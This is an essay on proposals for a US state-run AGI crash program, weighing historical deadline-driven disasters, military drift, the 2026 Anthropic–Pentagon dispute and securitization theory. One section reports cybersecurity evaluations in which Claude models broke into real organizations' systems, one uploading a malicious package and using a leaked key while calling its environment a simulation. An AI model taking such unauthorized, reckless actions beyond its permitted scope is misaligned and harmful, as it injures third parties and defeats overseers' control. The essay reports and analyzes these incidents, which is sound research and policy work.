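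A later search of the same data also found that players were considerably more likely to choose an unsafe step after their opponent had done so, and that players who had fallen behind took more unsafe steps than players who were ahead. The second finding is shaky, because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Volunteers playing for small sums are also in a very different situation from a cabinet or a laboratory, so accident records are better evidence.

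### What investigators blamed

| Case | Deadline | Shortcut | Harm | Did investigators blame the schedule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of igniting the atmosphere, 1942–46 | A bomb before Germany had one, then a test before the Potsdam conference | A full written analysis came only after the test | None | There was no inquiry |
| Los Alamos criticality accidents, 1945 and 1946 | The end of the war, then bomb tests in July 1946 | Dangerous experiments by hand | Two deaths | No, they blamed the method |
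| Mayak plutonium plant, from 1948 | A Soviet bomb as soon as possible | Waste poured into a river | About 124,000 people exposed | There was no public inquiry at the time |
| Apollo 1, January 1967 | A moon landing before 1970 | A ground test in pure oxygen that nobody had classed as hazardous | Three deaths | No, they blamed poor design, workmanship and management |
| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | By several accounts, a success in time for May Day | A crewed flight after failed uncrewed tests | One death | No, they blamed the parachute |
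| Challenger, January 1986 | 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990 | A launch in the cold against engineers' advice | Seven deaths | Yes |

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set off nuclear reactions that would burn up the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the reaction that Compton later recalled: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, Compton's enmity toward Nazi Germany was below 1, meaning that he considered a Nazi victory less bad than the catastrophe.

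The physicists went back to their calculations and found that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it. Hans Bethe said in an interview quoted by Nautilus that he "didn't believe it from the first minute." Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the trade-off between safety and speed, and write that Teller and others stayed worried until after the first test. The episode is at least as good an example of a hurried project that stopped to check its worst danger. The check was imperfect, since Teller and two colleagues wrote their full report only in 1946 and, as Nautilus notes, it stayed secret until 1973.

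The physicists also knew the relevant laws well enough to show that the disaster could not happen, even with generous assumptions about the bomb's heat. An AGI project would lack this advantage, because nobody has equations that could rule out a disaster caused by a superintelligent system.

The two deaths at Los Alamos fit the schedule claim poorly, because both accidents happened after the wartime rush had ended. Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core, alone and at night, about a week after Japan announced its surrender. He dropped one, setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold two halves of a metal shell apart, when the screwdriver slipped. The laboratory then moved such work to remote control. Both men may still have picked up their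 habits during the rush.

Mayak is a stronger case for the critics. In early 1949 its only reactor began to leak, and the Soviet Union had no spare uranium to reload it. Rather than wait for more, managers had workers pull out about 39,000 pieces of radioactive fuel and sort through them by hand so that the reactor could restart within weeks. Kurchatov helped and received a heavy dose of radiation. The bomb test followed that August.

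Most of the radioactivity went into the Techa River in 1950 and 1951, after the Soviet Union had met its first goal, because the plant still had too little storage and Stalin wanted more bombs. In 1957 a tank of stored waste exploded after its cooling failed, forcing more than 10,000 people from their homes. A deadline can therefore do much of its harm after it has passed, through whatever the builders left out to meet it. Haste was not the only cause, since the United States contaminated the land around its own plutonium plant at Hanford for decades, including long periods with no comparable emergency.

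It is unclear how much Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing contributed to the Apollo 1 fire. NASA's review board listed flammable materials, vulnerable wiring and a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. It concluded that engineers absorbed in the difficulties of space travel had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety." The board did not name the schedule as a cause, but Gene Kranz, a flight director, did. He recalled telling his controllers that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule" and had shut out the problems they saw every day. Kranz had firsthand knowledge of the work, but his account may reflect hindsight, since people looking back on a disaster tend to blame pressures they wish they had resisted.

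Soviet investigators gave a similarly narrow account of Soyuz 1. They found that Vladimir Komarov died because the main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve tangled. This does not explain why he was on board when all three earlier attempted uncrewed flights had gone badly, one of them ending in an explosion on the launch pad. A program with more time would probably have flown another uncrewed test first.

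Challenger is the only one of the six in which an official inquiry clearly blamed the schedule. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F because cold stiffened the rubber seals. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. It was about 36°F at launch, and a seal failed. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, found that the nation's dependence on the shuttle had created "relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate." A House committee reached much the same view.

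Even in the Challenger case, the link with politics is less direct than critics might claim. The Rogers Commission found no evidence for rumors that the White House had wanted the shuttle in orbit for the State of the Union address. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that nobody had knowingly put a launch date ahead of the crew's lives. In her account, engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights that ended safely, and they gradually came to treat the damage as normal.

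### Programs that stopped

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months. It rebuilt the capsule with a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced flammable materials, and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad. It still landed on the moon five months before Kennedy's deadline. The Soviet Union waited 18 months after the Soyuz 1 crash before it put another crew in a Soyuz, and NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after the Challenger disaster. Political deadlines and prestige did not prevent any of these halts.

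Two facts make the halts less reassuring. NASA had other work to finish during the halt after the fire, including a lunar lander that was running late, so the fire delayed the program by less than 20 months. All three halts also followed deaths, and the shuttle program had kept flying despite plenty of warning about its seals. If the first serious accident with a superintelligent system were a permanent loss of control, nobody could order a halt afterward, so an AGI project would have to stop in response to a warning, before any accident.

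Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop covid vaccines in 2020, did make time for safety before anyone was hurt. The government risked money by paying companies to manufacture vaccines before it knew whether they worked, but the large clinical trials still went ahead. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election that November. In October, despite White House resistance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted on about two months of data after the final dose, which ruled out approval before the vote. The first authorization came in December.

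Warp Speed rarely appears in arguments about crash programs, which reflects a wider problem with the evidence. A list of famous disasters leaves out rushed programs that went well and unhurried ones that went badly, so the six cases show how a deadline can lead to harm but not how often it does. Suppose 20 of 100 large programs were rushed and four of those ended in disaster, while 16 of the other 80 did too. The disaster rate would be 20% in both groups, yet a critic could still make rushing look dangerous by describing only the four.

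### Safety work that takes time

Some of the work of making AI safe goes faster with more money, such as running the same test on a thousand copies of a model at once. Other steps take a certain amount of time however much a project spends:

1. Engineers have to let a model work through long tasks to see how it behaves on them.
2. People have to read what it did, and outsiders need time to learn the system before they can judge it.
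3. When researchers find a fault they must work out its cause, retrain the model and test it again.
4. Some faults appear only after people have used a system for a while, so a careful developer expands its use in stages.

The checkpoint reviews in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would add to this. She suggests reviews before the main training run, before the refinement that follows it, before the project uses the model internally, and before it gives the model new permissions. If each review took six weeks, the four together would take 24 weeks for every model.

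Hastings-Woodhouse's reviews of a single model could take more time than a racing project had. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three competing labs get through it in 18 months, and a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. Progress accelerates so much that the second half of the advance takes about three months and accounts for three-quarters of the danger. The reviews would take nearly twice as long as that second half.

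In this scenario, giving safety research more computing power reduces risk less than giving it more time. Gan assumes that a lab which quadruples the share of its computing power going to safety learns only one and a half times as fast. If every lab raised that share from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Under the common rule it would be about 4%. Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group, so the absolute figures are weak evidence of real-world risk, and they shrink if the true danger is lower. The comparison also depends on the source of the danger. If it came mainly from having a powerful model in use, and safety researchers learned little from the delay, slowing down would only expose people for longer.

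### The same pressures without a state

AI companies have cut testing time even without pressure from a president. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that some of the company's testers were getting days instead of the months they once had. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said automation had made its tests more efficient, which may be partly true. The September 2026 accord between the White House and the leading companies would not change the incentive to rush, because, as Gan points out, it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

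Errors in AI testing also happen without state involvement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. An outside partner had built exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In August the company found a fourth case.

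In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with the public library most programmers use to download Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real.

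Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also behaved badly: they misread evidence in ways that let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. Its pre-release checks had not revealed anything so severe, and its researchers could not find a single root cause in the training. When they recreated the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%.

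Anthropic does not trace the break-ins to a release date, so they are better evidence of error than of haste. Haste did, however, affect the investigation. Anthropic wanted to tell the public quickly, so it used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the ones that contained the fourth incident. It found them only while gathering material for METR, an independent testing group. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. It gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, which Anthropic and METR can extend. Anthropic also regretted its initial certainty about what the models had believed.

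The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute, which was not in a race itself, had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Political and commercial deadlines

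If companies already hurry, critics need to show that a state would hurry more. A company that misses a launch date loses some customers and perhaps some investors, and it can often move the date without telling anyone, which a president who has promised the country a victory cannot do. A failed product also rarely threatens a company's survival, whereas officials who had called AGI a matter of national survival would find it hard to justify a six-month delay.

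On the other hand, a government can keep funding a project through a long halt. Congress kept paying for Apollo during the 20 months when nobody flew, while a young company that released no new product for that long would probably lose its customers and its best engineers. A state project could therefore halt for long periods more easily than the companies can, if someone with the authority to order a halt wanted one.

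How a deadline affects safety depends on what kind it is. Kennedy gave NASA more than eight years and a public end date, so after the Apollo 1 fire its managers could work out how much time they had left. The shuttle program had a flight rate to meet, so the pressure was constant. A project to beat China would have no fixed target of either kind. Its leaders would not know when China would finish, so they could never be sure they had a month to spare, and any alarming report about Chinese progress would immediately shorten the schedule.

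Safety also depends on who has the authority to block a decision. The FDA was outside Warp Speed and could hold it to a standard that the White House disliked. The engineers at Thiokol could object to the launch but could not stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse models her emergency pauses partly on Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the production line. She expects a project without such safeguards to favor whoever makes the least cautious estimate of the risk.

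Commercial deadlines can also add to the pressure of political ones. NASA had promised to carry satellites for paying customers, so some of the pressure on the shuttle's schedule was commercial. If an AGI project hired the existing companies as contractors and left them free to sell their own products, the same engineers would have to meet both the president's deadline and their company's product launch dates.

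## Would a defense-led project turn toward weapons?

Whoever set the deadlines for an AGI project would probably also decide what it worked on first. Critics expect that a project run by a defense department would drift toward weapons work, even if nobody ordered it.

Because general-purpose AI has no fixed use, its builders have to choose which abilities to test, which data to collect and who uses the system first. If defense officials ran the project, they would make those choices and would tend to favor their department's needs, even if the project's charter included commitments on medicine or energy.

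Suppose engineers have to choose between two versions of a model. Version A scores 80 on medical research and 60 on military planning, and version B scores 70 and 75. Managers who give military planning a tenth of the weight would pick A, by 78 to 70.5, but those who give it half would pick B, by 72.5 to 70. Dozens of choices like the second could move a project a long way toward military work.

Much of a model's ability comes from broad training on text and code, which would look similar under any sponsor. A turn toward weapons would show up mostly in later training, in specialized data and in how people used the finished system.

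### The Manhattan Project after Germany

The Manhattan Project aimed to build a weapon from the start, so it is not an example of a civilian program turning military. But it does show that a project can continue after people's reason for joining it is gone. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, and the work continued after Germany surrendered.

One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. As he recalled in *Rotblat Account*, General Groves said at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

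Security officers then accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and produced a file as evidence. He showed that much of the file was invented, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat said some of the scientists who stayed wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Engineers who joined an AGI project out of fear of China might stay for the same reasons after learning China was not racing.

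Rotblat's departure may be a less clear example of moral protest than it seems. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, describes a biographer's argument that the British pushed him out because they were quarreling with Groves over French scientists and it suited them to remove anyone on their team who was not British. This does not affect Rotblat's account of why the others stayed.

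The change of target from Germany to Japan was less sudden than it looked to the scientists. The project's leaders had never tied the bomb to Germany as closely as Rotblat had. In May 1943 a committee supervising the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the secretary of war to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, but the United States bombed Hiroshima without a demonstration.

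Civilian control did not end the work on weapons. In January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the Army's laboratories and plants, but its main job was still to supply the military. By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs, more than 20 times as many as in 1947. The commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but Truman told the commission to go ahead after the Soviet atomic test, and the United States tested one in 1952.

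Civilian uses of nuclear technology did follow, as Aschenbrenner expects them to for AGI, but military needs had already shaped the technology. The US Navy chose water-cooled reactors for its submarines, and most of the world's nuclear power plants now use them. A defense-led AGI project could also produce useful civilian products that reflect choices made for the military.

### NASA's civilian charter

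The United States took a different approach to space by creating a civilian agency, even though the armed forces had controlled nearly all early American space work. Day's *Invitation to Struggle*, a chapter in NASA's documentary history, recounts that President Eisenhower at first thought a separate civilian agency would be wasteful. But he disliked the armed services' scramble for control of space after Sputnik, and scientists did not want the military to run peaceful research, so he agreed to create NASA.

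In the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*, Congress made NASA, a civilian agency, responsible for space activities, except those associated mainly with weapons, military operations or defense. The president would settle disputes over which agency should do what. NASA's head had to come from civilian life, and NASA had to share information about its work as widely as practicable. But it also had to pass on discoveries of military value, and military officers could work there on loan.

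The Air Force did not give up easily. In April 1960 one of its divisions proposed a moon base that could become a "Lunar Based Earth Bombardment System." The same month, the Air Force chief of staff wrote to his staff that NASA might eventually be combined with the military. The letter leaked, and a congressional committee held hearings. President Kennedy then told the committee's chairman that he had no intention of putting NASA's work under the Department of Defense.

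In late 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed moving NASA's Gemini program, which was testing techniques for the moon landing, into the Pentagon. NASA argued that it needed Gemini to reach the moon, and McNamara settled for a planning board that changed little. NASA stayed civilian partly because of its charter, but also because President Kennedy had staked his reputation on the moon landing.

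The NASA precedent is weaker for AGI because military planners would find uses for AGI immediately, while the Air Force, as Day explains, spent more than a decade looking for a cost-effective military reason to put people in orbit and never found one. NASA's charter also did not keep the military out of space. The United States built spy satellites while NASA was going to the moon.

To win Air Force backing for the space shuttle, NASA agreed to a cargo bay large enough for big spy satellites and to wings suited to certain military flights. A civilian AGI agency that depended on the Pentagon as its largest customer could make similar concessions.

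### The military's use of AI in 2026

The American military already uses commercial AI widely. On May 1, 2026, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use," which includes helping commanders make decisions. The department wants an "AI-first fighting force." More than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its own AI platform in five months.

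The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, questioned how Congress and the public would find out what the military was doing with AI tools. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), sets the goal of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries." It directs agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay." Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies,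 although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

In a small example of drift, Trump also used the memorandum to tell the secretary of energy to use the Genesis Mission, then only six months old, to develop AI for national security missions. This was only partly a change, because the original order had named national security as one of the program's benefits and the Department of Energy already ran the nuclear weapons laboratories. But if a president can give a science program military work this easily, a charter that only describes a project's purpose will not keep the project civilian for long.

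### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In February 2026 the Department of War demanded that it allow any lawful use of Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop Anthropic's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He thought such weapons might eventually be vital for defense but that current AI was too unreliable for them.

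The department's spokesman said it had no interest in either use, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The dispute was mainly about who should decide. An advocate of state control can reasonably say that elected officials should, rather than a company's chief executive.

The department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which Amodei said the government had never before done to an American company. In August a California judge ruled that this was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different rule. The majority found that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani,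 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one.

"Any lawful use" is a weak limit if few laws restrict military AI. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that the department's limits on autonomous weapons are its own policy, so it could change them without Congress. Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days to update that policy. The law firm Crowell warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change how the United States uses AI in war. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves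 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a committee vote does not make them law.

### What a state project would change

The military already has access to most of the leading American models, so a state project would affect which customer developers build for more than whether military AI exists. Anthropic's disputed contract was worth $200 million. For a company earning $20 billion a year, that is only 1% of annual revenue, even if the full amount were paid in one year. Such a company would design its models mostly for programmers, offices and hospitals, and the military would adapt them. In a defense-led project, the military could be the main customer from the first training run.

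A state project would also make it harder for developers to refuse government uses of their AI. Anthropic lost government business over its two limits on such uses, but it kept its other customers and could sue. The head of a federal laboratory who objected to a use would have to persuade the president or resign, and Joseph Rotblat's resignation from the Manhattan Project did not slow work on the bomb. If the project absorbed the leading companies, engineers who objected would also have fewer other places to work.

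These changes would be smaller under the Commission's proposal because the companies would remain in business. But the proposal would involve the secretary of defense from the beginning, through the DX rating.

### Military control as a threat and as a safeguard

A defense-led project would probably alarm China more than a civilian one with the same budget. Outsiders would find it hard to judge the purpose of either, but putting generals in charge would encourage Chinese leaders to assume the worst. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that using the Manhattan Project as a model could set off a militarized race. They prefer an open, civilian program like Apollo, with practical goals in education, health care and cyber defense, and careful diplomacy with China. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so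 this view is not limited to opponents of military AI.

China would have reason to doubt a civilian label. In the 1950s, Eisenhower's officials wanted a scientific satellite to fly first partly to help establish a right to pass over other countries, which spy satellites would need later. The CIA put $2.5 million into the project. Chessen and Martell want their program to support American AI dominance and defense. Chinese analysts also follow the US military's contracts closely. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) came out within six weeks of the May agreements it analyzes.

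Some people think military control would make a project safer. Aschenbrenner expects better security and a clear chain of command. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since the 1950s without a reactor accident, which gives this view some support. The June memorandum requires agencies to test their AI systems and ensure that the systems are "controllable," meaning that people can monitor and correct them. Researchers who worry about loss of control want something similar.

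But engineers understand reactors far better than they understand superintelligence. Military control can also delay fixes to a faulty model. Suppose Anthropic or another developer found that a model on a classified network was deceiving its users. Under the June policy, the company could not disable the model on its own and would need the government's approval before making a material change. If approval took two weeks, the military would have to stop using the model in the meantime or keep using it despite knowing it was faulty. The rule does have a military purpose, because it would also prevent a company from cutting troops off in the middle of an operation.

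### Agency, budget and charter

If Congress decided to fund a project, it could reduce the drift toward weapons by putting a civilian agency in charge and paying for the work through a civilian budget. If the Pentagon wanted a military version of a model, it would have to pay for it from a separate budget line that Congress could see. This would make it harder for defense officials to redirect the main project gradually, and would limit how many contractors and commands came to depend on it. The Department of Energy would be an awkward choice because of its weapons laboratories.

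The charter could borrow from the 1958 act by requiring a civilian head and leaving weapons work to the Department of Defense. It should also cover choices the act did not have to address. For example, Congress could cap military tasks at 10% of the project's computing power, require the project to publish the share it uses for them, and put limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. To redirect the project, a president would then have to ask Congress to change the law or openly break it.

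These rules would do more to protect civilian work than to reassure China. The military could still use the finished model, as it uses commercial ones now. If the model gave its owner a decisive military advantage, Chinese leaders would fear it no matter which agency built it.

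## What happens when AGI is declared a national security emergency

A charter that capped military work would restrain a project only as long as presidents and Congress felt bound by it. If they came to believe that the country's survival depended on building AGI first, they could readily argue for lifting the cap and many other limits on the government's power.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

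Governments can win support for measures outside normal politics when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this process securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The issue need not be the most harmful one. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) notes, but governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and wars.

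The process has four parts, which Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, illustrate with the covid pandemic:

1. A speaker with authority declares a threat. In 2020 President Trump said the United States was "at war with an invisible enemy."
2. The speaker names something that must survive, in this case the nation and its people.
3. An audience decides whether to believe the speaker. It may be the public, a legislature or a small circle of officials.
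4. The speaker asks for extraordinary measures. Many governments imposed curfews and lockdowns, and Trump had two cabinet secretaries coordinate the production of medical supplies.

In securitization theory, a speech alone is only an attempt, called a "securitizing move," which succeeds if the audience accepts it. The strict test in the 1998 book, which Rita Floyd quotes, also requires emergency action and a break with the usual rules.

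*‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) distinguishes two forms of acceptance, moral support and a formal mandate such as a legislative vote. For example, Tony Blair had Parliament's approval but not the backing of public opinion when he took Britain into the Iraq war in 2003.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde usually prefer to keep issues in normal politics, where people can question the evidence, compare costs and change their minds. Once officials have established an emergency, fewer people make the decisions and it is harder to disagree with them. Wæver warned that leaders can declare a threat to gain control over an issue. He also thought such declarations encourage conflict and worsen security dilemmas.

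### Who accepted the claim about China

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission spoke with some authority, mainly to Congress, which would have to pay for the project. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover" on AGI. The implied threat was that China would get there first.

The recommendation's comparison with the wartime Manhattan Project implies, without stating, that the country would perish if it lost the race. Some later versions of securitization theory count analogies and metaphors as part of an attempt to securitize an issue.

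The White House has used similar language but has mostly presented AI as a prize to be won. The website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* has a promise to win the race and an AI competition for schoolchildren on the same page. It is therefore better evidence that the administration wants public enthusiasm than that it wants emergency powers.

Many members of Congress accept that China is a dangerous competitor in AI. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that members of both parties at a June hearing supported keeping the American lead. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report, with a classified annex, that compared Chinese AI models to telecom equipment from Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

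The committee was worried about Chinese models already running inside American companies. Its recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies use, and sharing information about threats. A government could do all of this through ordinary laws and budgets.

Congress has therefore accepted much of the Commission's account of the threat but, after two years, has not funded the project it proposed. Balzacq and colleagues write that scholars have never settled whether an audience must accept the threat, the proposed response or both for such an appeal to succeed. The Commission succeeded if Congress only had to accept the threat, but has so far failed if Congress also had to fund the project.

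The executive branch has gone further than Congress. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was an exceptional step against an American company, and export controls on chips have changed relations with China. Yet officials based these measures on existing law, and Anthropic could challenge the designation in court. Floyd notes that democracies often respond to threats without exceptional measures, so the strict test may miss real changes in policy.

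Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* describes securitization as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project at one end, microelectronics near the other, and energy production in between. As of December 2026, AI is probably somewhere near energy production. The government protects AI and wants it for the military, but companies still build it and sell it to almost anyone.

If Congress accepted the Commission's proposal, a president could start with the priority orders that the Defense Production Act already allows. The president might later ask for the power to take over private data centers, stop researchers from working abroad, and override state AI laws. A president who acted without Congress could lose in court. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep weapons production going during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

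China's leaders would need to persuade fewer people than an American president would. Balzacq and colleagues describe research on bird flu in which Vietnam's centralized government won acceptance for emergency measures, while Indonesia's leaders repeatedly met resistance from local authorities. An American president's problem would be closer to Indonesia's. If an American declaration convinced Xi Jinping that China was in danger, he could probably mobilize faster than the president who had made it.

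### The nuclear analogy

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds that nuclear weapons have become the dominant analogy for AI, ahead of electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

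The choice of analogy affects which questions politicians ask. If they compare AI to electricity, they ask how quickly hospitals and factories can use it safely, but if they compare it to the bomb, they ask who will have it first. A crash program is a sensible answer only to the second question, and it would use up the time that Gibbons wants.

She finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress have tried to limit it. The comparison is a good argument for checks on chief executives but a weaker one for a national project, which could give the decision about AI to the president, who already controls the nuclear weapons.

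The analogy also fails in an important respect, because a government keeps the bomb it builds, while an AI company may offer its model to the public. Most of the harm Gibbons describes comes from what malicious users then do with the model. A project designed to beat a foreign state would not necessarily address that danger.

Nuclear comparisons do not have to lead to a race. Gibbons notes that supporters of international AI rules borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Manhattan Project is the nuclear precedent that best suits people who want to build AGI first.

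### Race language as an argument against regulation

Treating an issue as a national security threat normally gives a government more power over it. But in American AI policy, politicians and companies have often used the Chinese threat to argue for less government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

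At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." The next month, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." In May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the moratorium did not become law.

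Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems but argues that deregulation would solve them only if it produced a lasting lead, the rules it removed were seriously slowing innovation, and the extra speed made the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gave up safeguards for speed might soon lose its lead too. Its rivals would also have a reason to drop their own rules.

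The point about short leads is persuasive against ordinary deregulation, but less so to someone who expects AI to start improving itself, because a few months could then be decisive. Abiri's evidence that good rules can help innovation comes largely from environmental regulation. Car exhaust rules did not require manufacturers to stop building better cars, whereas the strictest AI safety rules would deliberately delay more capable models, so their supporters have to show that the danger justifies the delay.

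Supporters of a state project could use the same argument against any rule that slowed it, even if Congress had at first regulated the project more strictly than it regulates companies now.

### When humanity is the thing in danger

A speaker can also say that a threat endangers everyone, which scholars call macrosecuritization because what must survive is larger than a state. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch opened his proposal for international control of atomic energy by telling the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead."

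Nathan Sears, a political scientist, studied why appeals to save humanity so often fail. His dissertation, as summarized on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, covers atomic energy in the 1940s, the negotiations to ban biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. No world government can act for humanity, so much depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears argues that appeals to save humanity compete with appeals to save the nation, and that the national appeals prevail when fear of a rival outweighs fear of the shared danger.

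He names three factors that affect the outcome: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. The first two now favor the national version in the United States, because China is close behind in AI and because companies and defense officials can gain money or authority from a race. Leaders' beliefs are less settled. A national project would strengthen the first two factors further by creating a large institution meant to beat China.

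Leaders might also ignore the danger of losing control of AI for reasons other than rivalry with China. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that policymakers tend to treat nuclear weapons and climate change as things humanity can live with indefinitely. If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, leaders could see AI the same way, and ending the rivalry would not be enough to make them act.

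The two fears lead to very different instructions for a government:

| Decision | If the danger is that China may win | If the danger is that everyone may lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | Stay ahead of China | Wait until people know how to control the system |
| American computing power | Give the project as much as it can use | Limit how much anyone can use for dangerous training |
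| A discovery that makes AI safer | Share it only if it doesn't help China catch up | Share it with China quickly |
| A pause in Chinese development | Use it to extend the lead | Use it to pause as well |

Some policies, such as protecting models from theft, reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that China builds superintelligence first. But a government must usually weigh one risk against the other. Suppose a one-year American pause would cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 6% but raise the chance that China gets there first from 20% to 40%. Officials who cared only about China would reject the pause, and those who cared only about control would accept it. If they counted both risks, the pause would be worthwhile only if losing control were more than five times as bad as China getting there first. Securitization makes that comparison harder because it exempts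 one danger from ordinary trade-offs.

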